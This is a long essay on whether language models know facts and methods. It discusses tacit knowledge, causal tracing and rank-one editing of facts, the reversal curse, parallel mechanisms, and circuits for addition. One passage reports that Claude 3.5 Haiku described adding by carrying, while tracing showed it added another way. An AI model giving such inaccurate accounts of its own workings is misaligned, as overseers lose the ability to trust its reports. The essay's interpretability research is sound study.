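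The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell others but don't, such as a trade secret or a step in a procedure that nobody thought to mention. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. For example, a cyclist in traffic must know what other people on the road expect, which differs between countries. Collins thinks the collective kind is the most serious obstacle for machines, since people acquire it by living among those who have it. A model without a body clearly lacks the knowledge that lets a cyclist balance, but it is less clear whether it lacks the knowledge that a community shares, since communities produce a great deal of writing.

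For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts, including academic papers, jokes, stories and pieces of code, and records of how people had judged them. One set of models predicted the judgements from criteria that the researchers could put into words or into a program. Another learned directly from the texts and judgements. For example, if the model with stated criteria picked the prize-winning paper out of a pair 74 per cent of the time and the directly trained one did so 80 per cent of the time, the gap would be six percentage points.

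The researchers found such gaps in all seven fields they studied. They estimate that people can articulate at least 85 per cent of the preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61 and 85 per cent in peer review, creative writing and humour. The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, as one might expect if the missing part were collective. Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown this. They tried to rule out other explanations, such as criteria nobody had yet thought of, but don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge in Collins's sense.

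If the missing part is tacit knowledge of that kind, a program can learn some of it from the record without attending a conference. Collins's followers could answer that predicting a community's verdicts is different from being able to give one, just as a pollster can predict an election accurately without having a vote. A community also changes its mind, and a model trained on last year's verdicts will not change with it unless someone retrains it.

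According to Chuma and colleagues, the mathematician Terence Tao noticed that people who obtain proofs by prompting a model often cannot answer questions about them or give talks, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. Chuma and colleagues, who propose their own memory system as part of the remedy, use the word "rootless" for results that reach a community without the usual understanding. Tao's observation complicates the claim that the user of a tool has the knowledge. A person who has checked the calculation knows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions, but may have no idea why the counterexample works or what to try next. People can supply that understanding afterwards, as Tao did when he wrote a "digestion" of the counterexample as an exercise for himself.

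### Deciding when to trust an answer

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that people who use models cannot avoid the distinctions that the tool view rejects. In their example, a model suggests an unusual diagnosis for a puzzling patient, and the doctor has to decide how far to trust it. She would naturally ask whether the model has understood the disease or is repeating medical language.

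Suppose she avoids the word "understood". Saying that the model computes probabilities for tokens doesn't help her, because it does that equally when its diagnosis is absurd. If she says that it matches patterns, she still has to distinguish matching based on the causes and symptoms of the disease from matching based on superficial features of the wording. A good test score is limited evidence, because a model can score 95 per cent partly through shortcuts. She could ask how well the model has done on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is wrong with the patient, which is what she wants to find out.

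So she needs to know something about how the model produces its answer. She may ask whether it responds to the factors that affect the disease, whether it would handle a new variation, or whether its answers to related questions fit together. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name, and they call this the reintroduction argument.

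Medical writers already do something similar. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* denies that a model has understanding or causal models of disease in the human sense. It still uses the words "knowledge", "reasoning" and even "meta-knowledge", but only in "a careful and qualified sense".

Researchers can sometimes answer the doctor's question. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision, which is a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not name that disease, but the model's activations represented it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model's first suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the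 bile ducts or gallbladder. This result gives some reason to trust the model with this type of case, though it comes from one prompt and an older model.

Goddu and colleagues have a good reply. A traveller also wants to know whether the maker of her map surveyed the coast or guessed at it. She can distinguish a good map, which preserves the structure of the land, from a bad one without crediting either with understanding. The doctor may likewise be asking for a good tool. Queloz and Beckmann could respond that a map only covers places somebody has already drawn, while the doctor needs a model that can handle a new patient. That difference is real, but weather simulations also handle new cases, and few people would say that the simulations understand the weather. The argument does seem to show that "it's only statistics" is no use to the doctor, but not that whatever passes her test is more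 than a very good instrument.

### From understanding to knowledge

Queloz and Beckmann's argument is about understanding. They mention knowledge only in passing, noting that the many parallel mechanisms inside a model also complicate claims about what it knows. Part of their argument also applies to knowledge. A user who asks where the Eiffel Tower is and reads "Paris" may wonder whether the answer comes from something that usually gets such things right, or whether the model would have named any plausible city. This is the ordinary difference between knowing and guessing, and it is close to what Paul's conditions for instrumental knowledge require.

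For a fact like this, however, the user can manage without the word "knows". She can easily identify similar questions and check a sample of the answers, so it is enough for her to call the model "reliable about landmarks". The doctor could not do this because her case was unusual. The argument is therefore weaker for well-known facts than for answers that the model has to work out, where it is hard to separate knowing the answer from understanding the subject.

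In 1990 the philosopher Edward Craig suggested that people have the concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. If so, anyone who has to choose which models to believe will need that concept, or something very like it. But Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of information. A forester who says how old a tree is acts as an informant, while the rings in its trunk are only a source. Goddu and colleagues would presumably class a model with the rings. However, users ask a model a question and decide whether to believe the answer, whereas a forester uses their own knowledge to interpret the rings. Defenders of the tool view can reply that users are really trusting the people who built the model, but those people often cannot tell which of its answers are right.

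## Does one stored fact lie behind many answers?

A language model may state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, suggest a train to Paris to someone who wants to see it, and name the Seine when asked which river flows past it. The model could be using one stored fact for all three answers, or it could have learned each answer separately.

How much a shared stored fact matters depends on what we mean by knowledge. Davies's tacit knowledge requires the answers to have a shared internal cause. Ordinary belief must be fairly consistent and support inferences, for instance from the tower's location to the nearest river, but on an interpretationist view it doesn't matter what produces this pattern. Paul's instrumental knowledge requires neither a shared cause nor such inferences, so a model could have it even if it had learned every answer separately.

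### Finding what carries the answer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where in a model a fact enters the computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in".

1. *Clean run.* The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activations.
2. *Corrupted run.* They add random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Eiffel Tower". This hides which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Paris" drops.
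3. *Restored run.* They leave the noise in place but copy one activation from the clean run back into its original position, then let the computation continue.

If "Paris" becomes probable again in the third run, the restored activation carried information that the answer needs. The size of the effect is

P("Paris" | noise, one activation restored) − P("Paris" | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which adding noise to the name of the Space Needle cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Average effects are smaller. When Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right word by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name ("Tower" in "Eiffel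 Tower"), recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at this position came from the multilayer perceptrons and little from attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, perceptrons in the middle layers add what the model has learned about that subject. Attention layers later copy the relevant part to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how one step can recall several facts. A perceptron that receives the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge can turn it into a mixture of the patterns for "in San Francisco", "completed in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". They add that attention layers also recall some facts.

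### Moving the tower to Rome

Tracing shows where information passes during one computation. To find out how the weights store it, Meng and colleagues changed them, using a method called rank-one model editing, or ROME. (The tower's new location is also Rome, which is a coincidence of names.)

They treat one table of weights in a perceptron, W, as a memory. A list of numbers called the key, k, stands for the subject. Multiplying the key by W gives another list, the value, which stands for what the model has learned about that subject. The edit has three steps.

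1. The researchers run the model on texts that end with "Eiffel Tower" after various random openings, and average the resulting keys.
2. They search for a new value, v, that leads the model to say "Rome" when a prompt asks for the tower's location. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that it remains a tower.
3. They change W so that the tower's key now gives the new value.

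In the simplest case, the last step is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The full version also accounts for which keys are common in ordinary text. The change is "rank-one" because one column and one row of numbers determine all of it.

A small example shows why such an edit can be selective. Suppose the tower's key is (1, 0), the value for Paris is (1, 0) and the value for Rome is (0, 1). The edit changes the tower's value by (−1, 1). A landmark with the key (0, 1) keeps its value because its key doesn't overlap with the tower's. A landmark with the key (0.1, 0.99) overlaps slightly, so its value changes by a tenth as much, (−0.1, 0.1). A prompt that never produces anything like the tower's key is unaffected, even if its answer ought to depend on where the tower is.

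### How far the edit spreads

On their project page, Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from merely saying a sentence. An edit that changes what a model knows should affect other wordings of the same fact, but not other facts. They tested this with thousands of false statements, each with paraphrases and with questions about similar subjects. If the false statement was about where the Eiffel Tower is, one such question might be where the Louvre is.

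| Model and method | New answer beats the old one, edited statement | New answer beats the old one, paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, ordinary further training on the new statement | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, the same with a limit on how far weights can move | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, rank-one edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
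| GPT-J, rank-one edit | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary training spread the new answer to many subjects it should not have affected, and limiting the training made it miss about half the paraphrases. The rank-one edit did well on both tests. But the percentages count any case where the new answer is even slightly more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable by an average of 97.9 percentage points in the edited statement and 62.7 in the paraphrases, so the edit had a weaker effect on wordings that the researchers had not used to make it.

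The edited model also applied the change when the prompt didn't ask directly where the tower was. After the edit moved the tower to Rome, GPT-J treated it as being there in a prompt about travelling from Berlin, and suggested Roman sights when asked what was nearby. By contrast, when Meng and colleagues edited attention in a later layer, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer fairly well on the edited prompt but failed completely on paraphrases. That edit changed the model's output in one context, as we would expect from editing a single path in a network that had memorised its prompts.

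Budding's case for tacit knowledge rests mainly on these results. They show that many prompts about the tower pass through a common state, and that changing what follows from this state changes the answers to all of them. They don't show whether the old fact was there too.

### Where the fact was before

Hase and colleagues asked whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, traced each one, and edited it at various layers. If an edit replaces a stored fact, edits should succeed more often at the layer that holds the fact.

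The researchers found almost no connection between how strongly tracing linked a fact to a layer and how well edits to that layer worked. At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, edits succeeded slightly less well for facts with a strong trace there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the traces raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing located many facts in the first three layers or in layers 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 could still change them. Tracing also hardly helped to predict success when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen a fact rather than replace it.

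A successful edit may override a fact stored elsewhere, so it doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Similarly, if every car bound for Paris crosses the same bridge, a sign on the bridge could send them all to Rome. This would show that the cars share a bridge, but not that anything on it had been directing them to Paris. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so.

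The result weakens the original hypothesis less than it may seem, because Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. It is a stronger objection to using editing as evidence of tacit knowledge, because Davies requires that the answers the model already gives have a common cause, and an edit might create one where none existed. Tracing avoids this problem because it restores the model's own activations, but it shows where information travels rather than which weights supplied it.

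Later work gives more reason to treat edited facts as unusual. *But is it really in Rome*, an online essay on the limits of the original editing method, reports that the method's successor, MEMIT, spreads each edit over five or six layers. MEMIT can make thousands of edits, whereas the original method began to damage the model after about ten. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of an edit can reveal which layer someone has changed. Facts that a model learns in training presumably leave no such clear mark.

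### Facts that follow from the edited one

A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would stop naming it as the famous tower in Paris and would expect to find it if she explored Rome. Tests in *But is it really in Rome*, most of them on GPT-2, suggest that a model edited to place the tower in Rome draws such conclusions only if the prompt names the tower.

After the edit, the model answered a question about how to get to the Eiffel Tower with directions past the Colosseum. But when asked for the famous tower in Rome, it answered "Colosseum", and when asked for the famous tower in Paris, it still answered "Eiffel Tower". In one case it completed the sentence about Paris with "Eiffel Tower" and then added that the tower was in Rome.

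Edits also failed when a prompt described the subject instead of naming it. An edit that gave Jeff Bezos French as his mother tongue worked whenever his name appeared, but when the prompt mentioned "the founder of Amazon" instead, the model's answer was Spanish. An edit about where cheese comes from had no effect on "fromage", although similar edits did change the probabilities for cheddar, feta and other cheeses. An edit to one fact can therefore miss answers that depend on it and alter others that don't. In another project, after an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, the model continued a sentence about the Louvre with the claim that Barack Obama was from Rome.

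These results show that the edited association was not the common cause of all the answers that ought to depend on the tower's location. They come from a few prompts on small models, however, and the essay warns that they varied with the wording. They also don't show that the models were bad at inference, because the researcher changed one table of weights and gave the model no opportunity to work out the consequences. Altering a single memory in a person's brain might leave similar contradictions.

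Larger models may represent subjects in a more unified way. Beckmann and Queloz describe a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in descriptions that do not name it, and in pictures. When researchers amplified this pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge whatever the topic, and even claimed to be the bridge. An edit attached to such a pattern could plausibly take effect for both "cheese" and "fromage". But a model with a shared representation of the bridge may still lack a shared representation of a fact about it. It could recognise the bridge from any description and still use one mechanism to answer questions about where it is and another to answer questions about San Francisco's landmarks.

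### A is B, but is B A?

Ordinary training can produce a failure similar to the one with Rome and the tower. If a model learns from text that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* (both are fictional), it may answer correctly when asked what she directed but not when asked who directed the film. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse.

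A fair test needs some care, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, because swapping two names in a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. If A stands in relation R to B, the test must use the inverse relation:

A R B, therefore B R⁻¹ A

The reverse of "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is "Paris contains the Eiffel Tower", but Paris also contains many other things. If a model answers "the Louvre" when asked what is in Paris, that doesn't show it failed to reverse the fact. A film with one director makes a cleaner test, because only one answer to "Who directed it?" is correct.

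Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what happens inside a model when training removes the reversal curse. They trained models on many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but on the test facts in one direction only. With ordinary next-word training, accuracy on the reversed test facts was close to zero.

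They then trained a four-billion-weight version of Gemma to reproduce whole sentences after being shown them with words missing. This raised its accuracy to 45 per cent on fictional celebrities and 16.7 per cent on nonsense words. BERT, an older kind of model that fills gaps using the words on both sides, reached 86.4 and 60.2 per cent. Accuracy fell back to zero if the missing words never included the name that the reversed question asked for, such as the director's name in answer to "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?"

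This could still have led the models to store each fact once, in a form that works in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of that. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A probe also could not tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from the step to certain other facts, including unrelated ones in Gemma. The researchers concluded that the models probably store two entries. The probe could detect only simple, linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the two directions remains possible.

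Consistent answers may not come from a single stored fact, because the improved models often answered in both directions yet seemed to have learned each fact twice. One possible reason is that, in the key-value picture of the perceptrons, a key retrieves a value but the value does not retrieve the key (*DiffER*, 2026), so a memory that leads from the tower to Paris doesn't lead back.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to the order of words in training, and reports controlled experiments in which they largely disappeared when the training text contained both orders. The failures therefore don't show that such models cannot grasp inverse relations. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the data they used for further training and raised the score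 of a model with one billion weights from nearly zero to 50 per cent on reversed facts, which suggests that the curse is not a fixed limit of models that predict the next word.

All these models are far smaller than the strongest of 2026, which have also been trained on text that states famous facts in every order. A large model that can name the city when asked about the tower, and the tower when asked about Paris, may have stored one fact or two, and quizzing it will not show which. People sometimes show a milder form of the same asymmetry. A learner of French may recognise "fromage" when she reads it but fail to think of it when she wants to buy cheese, and nobody would say she doesn't know what the word means.

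### Several routes to one answer

Queloz and Beckmann use the term "polyphony" to describe how many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute in parallel to a language model's answer. These mechanisms may support, replace or drown out one another. Queloz and Beckmann compare the model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes on a shared table, adds its own and leaves. The panels stand for the model's layers and the notes for its activations. Some jurors reason well, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but the jury has to give a single verdict on the last day.

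In one example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One route led from Dallas to Texas and, combined with the request for a capital, to Austin. Another led directly from Dallas to Austin. The first route uses the fact that Dallas is in Texas, while the second may need only an association between the two cities. If the question were about Dallas, Oregon, the direct route would push the model towards the wrong capital.

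Suppose researchers disabled the link between Dallas and Texas and the model still answered "Austin". They could not conclude that the link had played no part before, because the shortcut might now be producing the answer alone. They also could not conclude that disabling the link had left the model with no good route to the answer. Queloz and Beckmann call this second mistake the localisation fallacy, which is finding one sound mechanism for a task and assuming that the model cannot do the task properly without it.

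Experiments show that smaller models can contain considerable duplication. When researchers suppress a part of GPT-2 that copies a name into the answer, parts in later layers often take over. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the same model twenty times for a small set of connections sufficient for a task, penalising the reuse of connections from earlier searches. They found several sets with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable.

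The mechanisms can also conflict. Queloz and Beckmann describe models in which one part correctly detects whether an argument is logically valid, while other parts respond to how plausible its premises sound. When a valid argument has absurd premises, the parts that respond to plausibility can outweigh the one that detects validity. Something similar may happen with facts. A model might have a mechanism that reliably links the Eiffel Tower to Paris and still answer "Lyon" to an oddly worded question, because the wording activates a stronger but less reliable association.

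Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that the models of the time often gave different answers when the same question was reworded. Meng and colleagues mention this as possible evidence that the models lacked general knowledge of some facts. But if several mechanisms compete to produce an answer, a model may have a good mechanism and still answer inconsistently, because a different one sometimes determines the answer. Consistent answers can also come from several good mechanisms that agree, so they don't prove that there is only one.

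When people say that someone knows where the Eiffel Tower is, they expect her to recognise it from a description, notice when a guidebook puts it in the wrong city, and use its location when planning a trip. Queloz and Beckmann grant that the human brain also does many things in parallel, but these abilities go together in people reliably enough for the word "knows" to be useful. They go together less reliably in models. "The model knows that the tower is in Paris" may fairly summarise the model's answers to a wide range of questions, but we can predict less about its next answer from that sentence than we could from the same sentence about a person.

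Queloz and Beckmann propose that assessments of a model's understanding separate how good its mechanisms are from how reliably those mechanisms control what it says. The same distinction would make claims about factual knowledge more precise. One model might have an accurate and general representation of where things are in Paris that rarely determines its answers, while another might answer almost entirely from a crude association between "Eiffel" and "Paris". The second model could easily score higher on a simple quiz.

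### One change to every dependent answer

The most direct test for a single stored fact would be to find one intervention that changes every answer that depends on the fact and leaves all other answers unchanged. Researchers would have to list the dependent answers in advance. For a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the list might begin like this.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
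| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Rome |
| Which river is near the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair? | The Seine | The Tiber |
| Are the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum in the same city? | No | Yes |
| Is there a famous iron tower near the Colosseum? | No | Yes |
| What currency does a visitor to the Eiffel Tower need? | The euro | The euro |
| Which city is the Sacré-Cœur in? | Paris | Paris |

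The second and fourth questions do not name the tower, and the fourth mentions Rome and requires the model to recall the tower. The 2022 edits failed on both kinds of question. The currency question depends on the tower's location, but its answer should stay the same because France and Italy both use the euro, so it would detect an edit that had merely disrupted everything the model associates with the tower.

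Some entries need judgement. If the tower were in Rome, it isn't obvious whether the 1889 World's Fair would also have taken place there, or what Paris would be famous for instead. *But is it really in Rome* points out that people would have to work out such consequences too. A fair list would leave out questions on which sensible people would disagree.

Writing in a new fact would also not be enough, since the edit might override the old one. Researchers should first suppress whatever they think holds the fact and check that all the dependent answers lose "Paris", then restore it and check that they recover. If a single change had both effects and left other answers unchanged, it would be very strong evidence of a common cause in Davies's sense. It would also show much of the consistency and inference that an interpretationist requires for belief.

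A failure would be harder to interpret, because a second mechanism might have preserved some answers after the first was suppressed. The researchers would then have to suppress several mechanisms together and count how many it took to change all the answers. Suppose a model gives 20 answers that depend on the tower's location, and three mechanisms each suffice for all 20. The answers would change only if the researchers suppressed all three. This model would not meet Davies's requirement of one mechanism as he states it, but it would be much more like a network with one shared unit for the tower than one with 20 separate paths.

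## Is knowing how different from knowing facts in a model?

When a model answers questions about the Eiffel Tower, researchers can write down the fact they are looking for. It is harder to say what a model knows when it correctly adds 36 and 59. It may know facts about how to add, or it may be able to add without knowing any. Philosophers have disagreed about the same question in people since the 1940s.

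### Ryle's regress and the replies to it

Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that a person acts intelligently only by first considering some fact or rule about how to act. On this view, a good cook thinks of the recipe and then follows it. But thinking of a recipe is itself an act she can do well or badly, since she may think of the wrong one, or of the right one too late. If intelligent action always required considering a rule first, she would need a rule for which recipe to think of, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on, and she would never start cooking. Ryle concluded that some intelligent action must come from knowledge-how that is not knowledge of facts.

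The argument applies to language models. If a prompt gives the rules of long addition, something in the model's weights still has to apply them. Adding rules about how to apply those rules would not help, because something would have to apply the new rules too.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson answered Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001). They denied that using knowledge of a fact requires a separate act of considering it. Someone who knows that a door opens when she turns the handle can use this knowledge just by turning the handle, so the regress never starts. Their own account is roughly that

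S knows how to do A if and only if, for some way w of doing A, S knows that w is a way for S to do A.

Stanley and Williamson treat "knows how" like "knows where" and "knows when", which also report knowledge of facts. This view has difficulty with a beginner who watches a cyclist and thinks, correctly, "that is a way for me to ride a bicycle". She knows this fact but would fall off. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that she must think of the way in practical terms, not just as something she sees someone doing. Critics suspect that thinking of it in practical terms is simply having the ability. Stanley and Williamson reply with the example of a pianist who has lost both arms and seems still to know how to play, although she no longer can.

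Robert Stalnaker suggested in 2012 that skill may seem entirely different from knowing facts because we picture knowing a fact too narrowly, as having a sentence in mind and being ready to assert it. A driver who knows that the bridge is closed may show it by turning left or leaving home earlier, without ever saying so. If knowing a fact consists partly in being able to act on it, a skill can be knowledge of facts and still be practical.

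### Declarative and procedural programs

In the 1970s AI researchers had a similar dispute about how to build programs. John McCarthy and others wanted to store knowledge as statements, separate from a general program that drew conclusions from them. Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert and their colleagues at MIT preferred to build knowledge into procedures for particular tasks. In 1975 Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU used procedures to converse about toy blocks, compared this dispute to the philosophers' one and thought each approach had advantages.

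A program could use the statement that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays in many ways, such as answering a question, planning a week in Paris, or inferring from the museum's open doors that today isn't Tuesday. A procedure that removes the Louvre from every Tuesday plan helps only with planning, but it runs quickly, and the program doesn't have to work out when the statement is relevant.

The psychologist John Anderson included both knowing facts and knowing how in his 1982 theory of how people acquire skills. A learner begins with facts, such as a teacher's instructions, and works through them step by step. Practice turns these facts into rules of the form "if this is the goal and that is the situation, do this", and the learner no longer has to recall the instructions. A touch typist who cannot say where the keys are may once have known the layout as a set of facts. Anderson also expected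 these rules to be tied to particular uses, so practice in one use of a fact might do little for another.

Something a little like this can happen in a neural network. Queloz and Beckmann describe how a small network learned addition that starts again at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. At first it seemed only to memorise the examples. After much more training, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply, and a compact general method had replaced the memorised answers. Unlike Anderson's learner, who starts with a description of the method, the network reached its method from many particular sums.

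The old dispute continues among people who build agents. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) argues that language models hold procedures only implicitly, where nobody can easily inspect or correct them. It favours a graph of goals and prerequisites. In the video game Minecraft, for example, making a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, and mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. Without such a graph, models often proposed impossible steps, such as smelting diamond instead of mining the ore. The agent turns the relevant part of the graph into text and puts it in the prompt. In 1970s terms, this text is declarative knowledge *about* a procedure, which the model must still apply.

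### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Nobody programmed Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, to do arithmetic. To find out how it adds, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a second network to imitate parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They traced which units contributed to an answer, then tested the results by changing activations in the original model.

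For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One combines rough sizes, "something near 36" and "something near 60", to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Unlike the two routes from Dallas to Austin, neither path is enough to produce the answer by itself. The two together are enough, because if the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, that sum lies between 87 and 97, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

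The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same paths as before, with no carrying. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account by Claude's maker, Anthropic, suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them without such guidance.

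The model's reply is false as a report of what it did, but it correctly describes *a* way to add. This is a problem for a simple use of Stanley and Williamson's formula. The model can state that carrying is a way to add, so it seems to meet much of the condition for knowing how to add. But being able to state this doesn't explain why it got 95. Stanley and Williamson could answer that the model also knows, in practical terms and without words, that combining a rough size with a last digit is a way to add. They would then need a reason to call the two paths knowledge of a fact rather than just a mechanism that works.

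One reason might be that the paths have many uses. The units that combine a final 6 with a final 9 were active even where nobody had asked for a sum. In an astronomical table, they helped predict that an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. They were also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these units with the ones for two final 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the model was adding.

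The model can also use a sum without stating it. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it represents the 9 and uses it in the multiplication. This goes well beyond a memorised list of answers, though the paths include a memorised table of one-digit sums, much as people's methods do. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and these examples come from that quarter.

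### One adder for numbers and months

Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights, is a more thoroughly tested case. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, where moving six places round would give the answer. It uses the same adder for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

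The adder represents a number n by its position on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the angle is

360° × n / T

with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4 and 14 share the angle 144°. With period 20, 4 is at 72° and 14 is at 252°, so the model can tell them apart. Small periods are useful as well. When the researchers switched off just two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the probabilities shifted towards neighbouring wrong answers.

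Three kinds of evidence support the claim that there is one adder.

- The researchers copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model then tended to answer "February". It followed such transplants about as reliably as it normally answers questions about months.
- They copied activations from "six months after August" into ordinary sums. In over 60 per cent of such transplants the model gave the expected sum, here 14, or that sum plus 100. The transplants never led it to answer with a month.
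- They found 28 neurons in one layer that do most of the adding. Switching these off cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the *other* neurons of the same kind in that layer cut it only to 86.

By Davies's standard, this is good evidence that the model tacitly knows a general rule, since one mechanism underlies answers of quite different kinds. This knowledge also combines fact and method, because the adder cannot use "August" until the model supplies the fact that August is the eighth month.

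In the same experiments, the model often failed on longer intervals, such as twenty months after October. Yet when Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions it had got wrong, the correct sum appeared 63 per cent of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but could not convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June. It also could not do explicit modular arithmetic, in which 14 becomes 2 when the modulus is 12, although it correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about intervals of up to twelve months. The study covers one model and only addition questions, so it does not show how the model would work out which month came four months before July.

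### What training documents contribute

Another way to compare facts with methods is to ask where a model learned each. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each of five million training documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or solving an equation.

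Removing a document and training the whole model again would measure its influence directly, but at enormous cost. The researchers instead estimated what would happen if a document x counted slightly more in training:

influence of x on an answer ≈ −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L(x) is the model's training penalty on the document, and H describes how sharply the overall penalty curves as the weights change. Roughly, a document has a large positive influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

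For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. The mathematical answers weren't simply missing from the sample, since a wider search of it found solution steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

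The influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to show how to do the task. Documents with code or a formula for calculating a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others too, whereas each factual question mostly depended on its own documents.

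Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn a procedure from many documents rather than retrieving an answer from one. They examined only a small sample of the training data, so the decisive documents for mathematics may be rare ones that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found are so clearly relevant.

It is less clear that the result separates knowledge-how from knowledge-that. A formula for the slope of a line is also a fact, and one that a document can state:

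m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

The experiment compares particular facts, such as the height of Mount Everest, with general methods. A better comparison would include general facts that have to be applied. For example, a model might be asked whether an unfamiliar animal has a backbone when its training text says only that the animal is a mammal and that mammals have backbones. If the documents about mammals in general helped with many such questions, the pattern would look like the one for slopes, even though answering them would take no skill beyond drawing a simple conclusion.

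### Defining a concept and using it

A student who can recite the rule for a French past participle may still get the exercises wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models for the same gap between stating a rule and applying it, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model had to define a concept, judge whether given examples fit it, produce an example under some constraint, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

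The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but they often made mistakes when using the concepts they had defined correctly.

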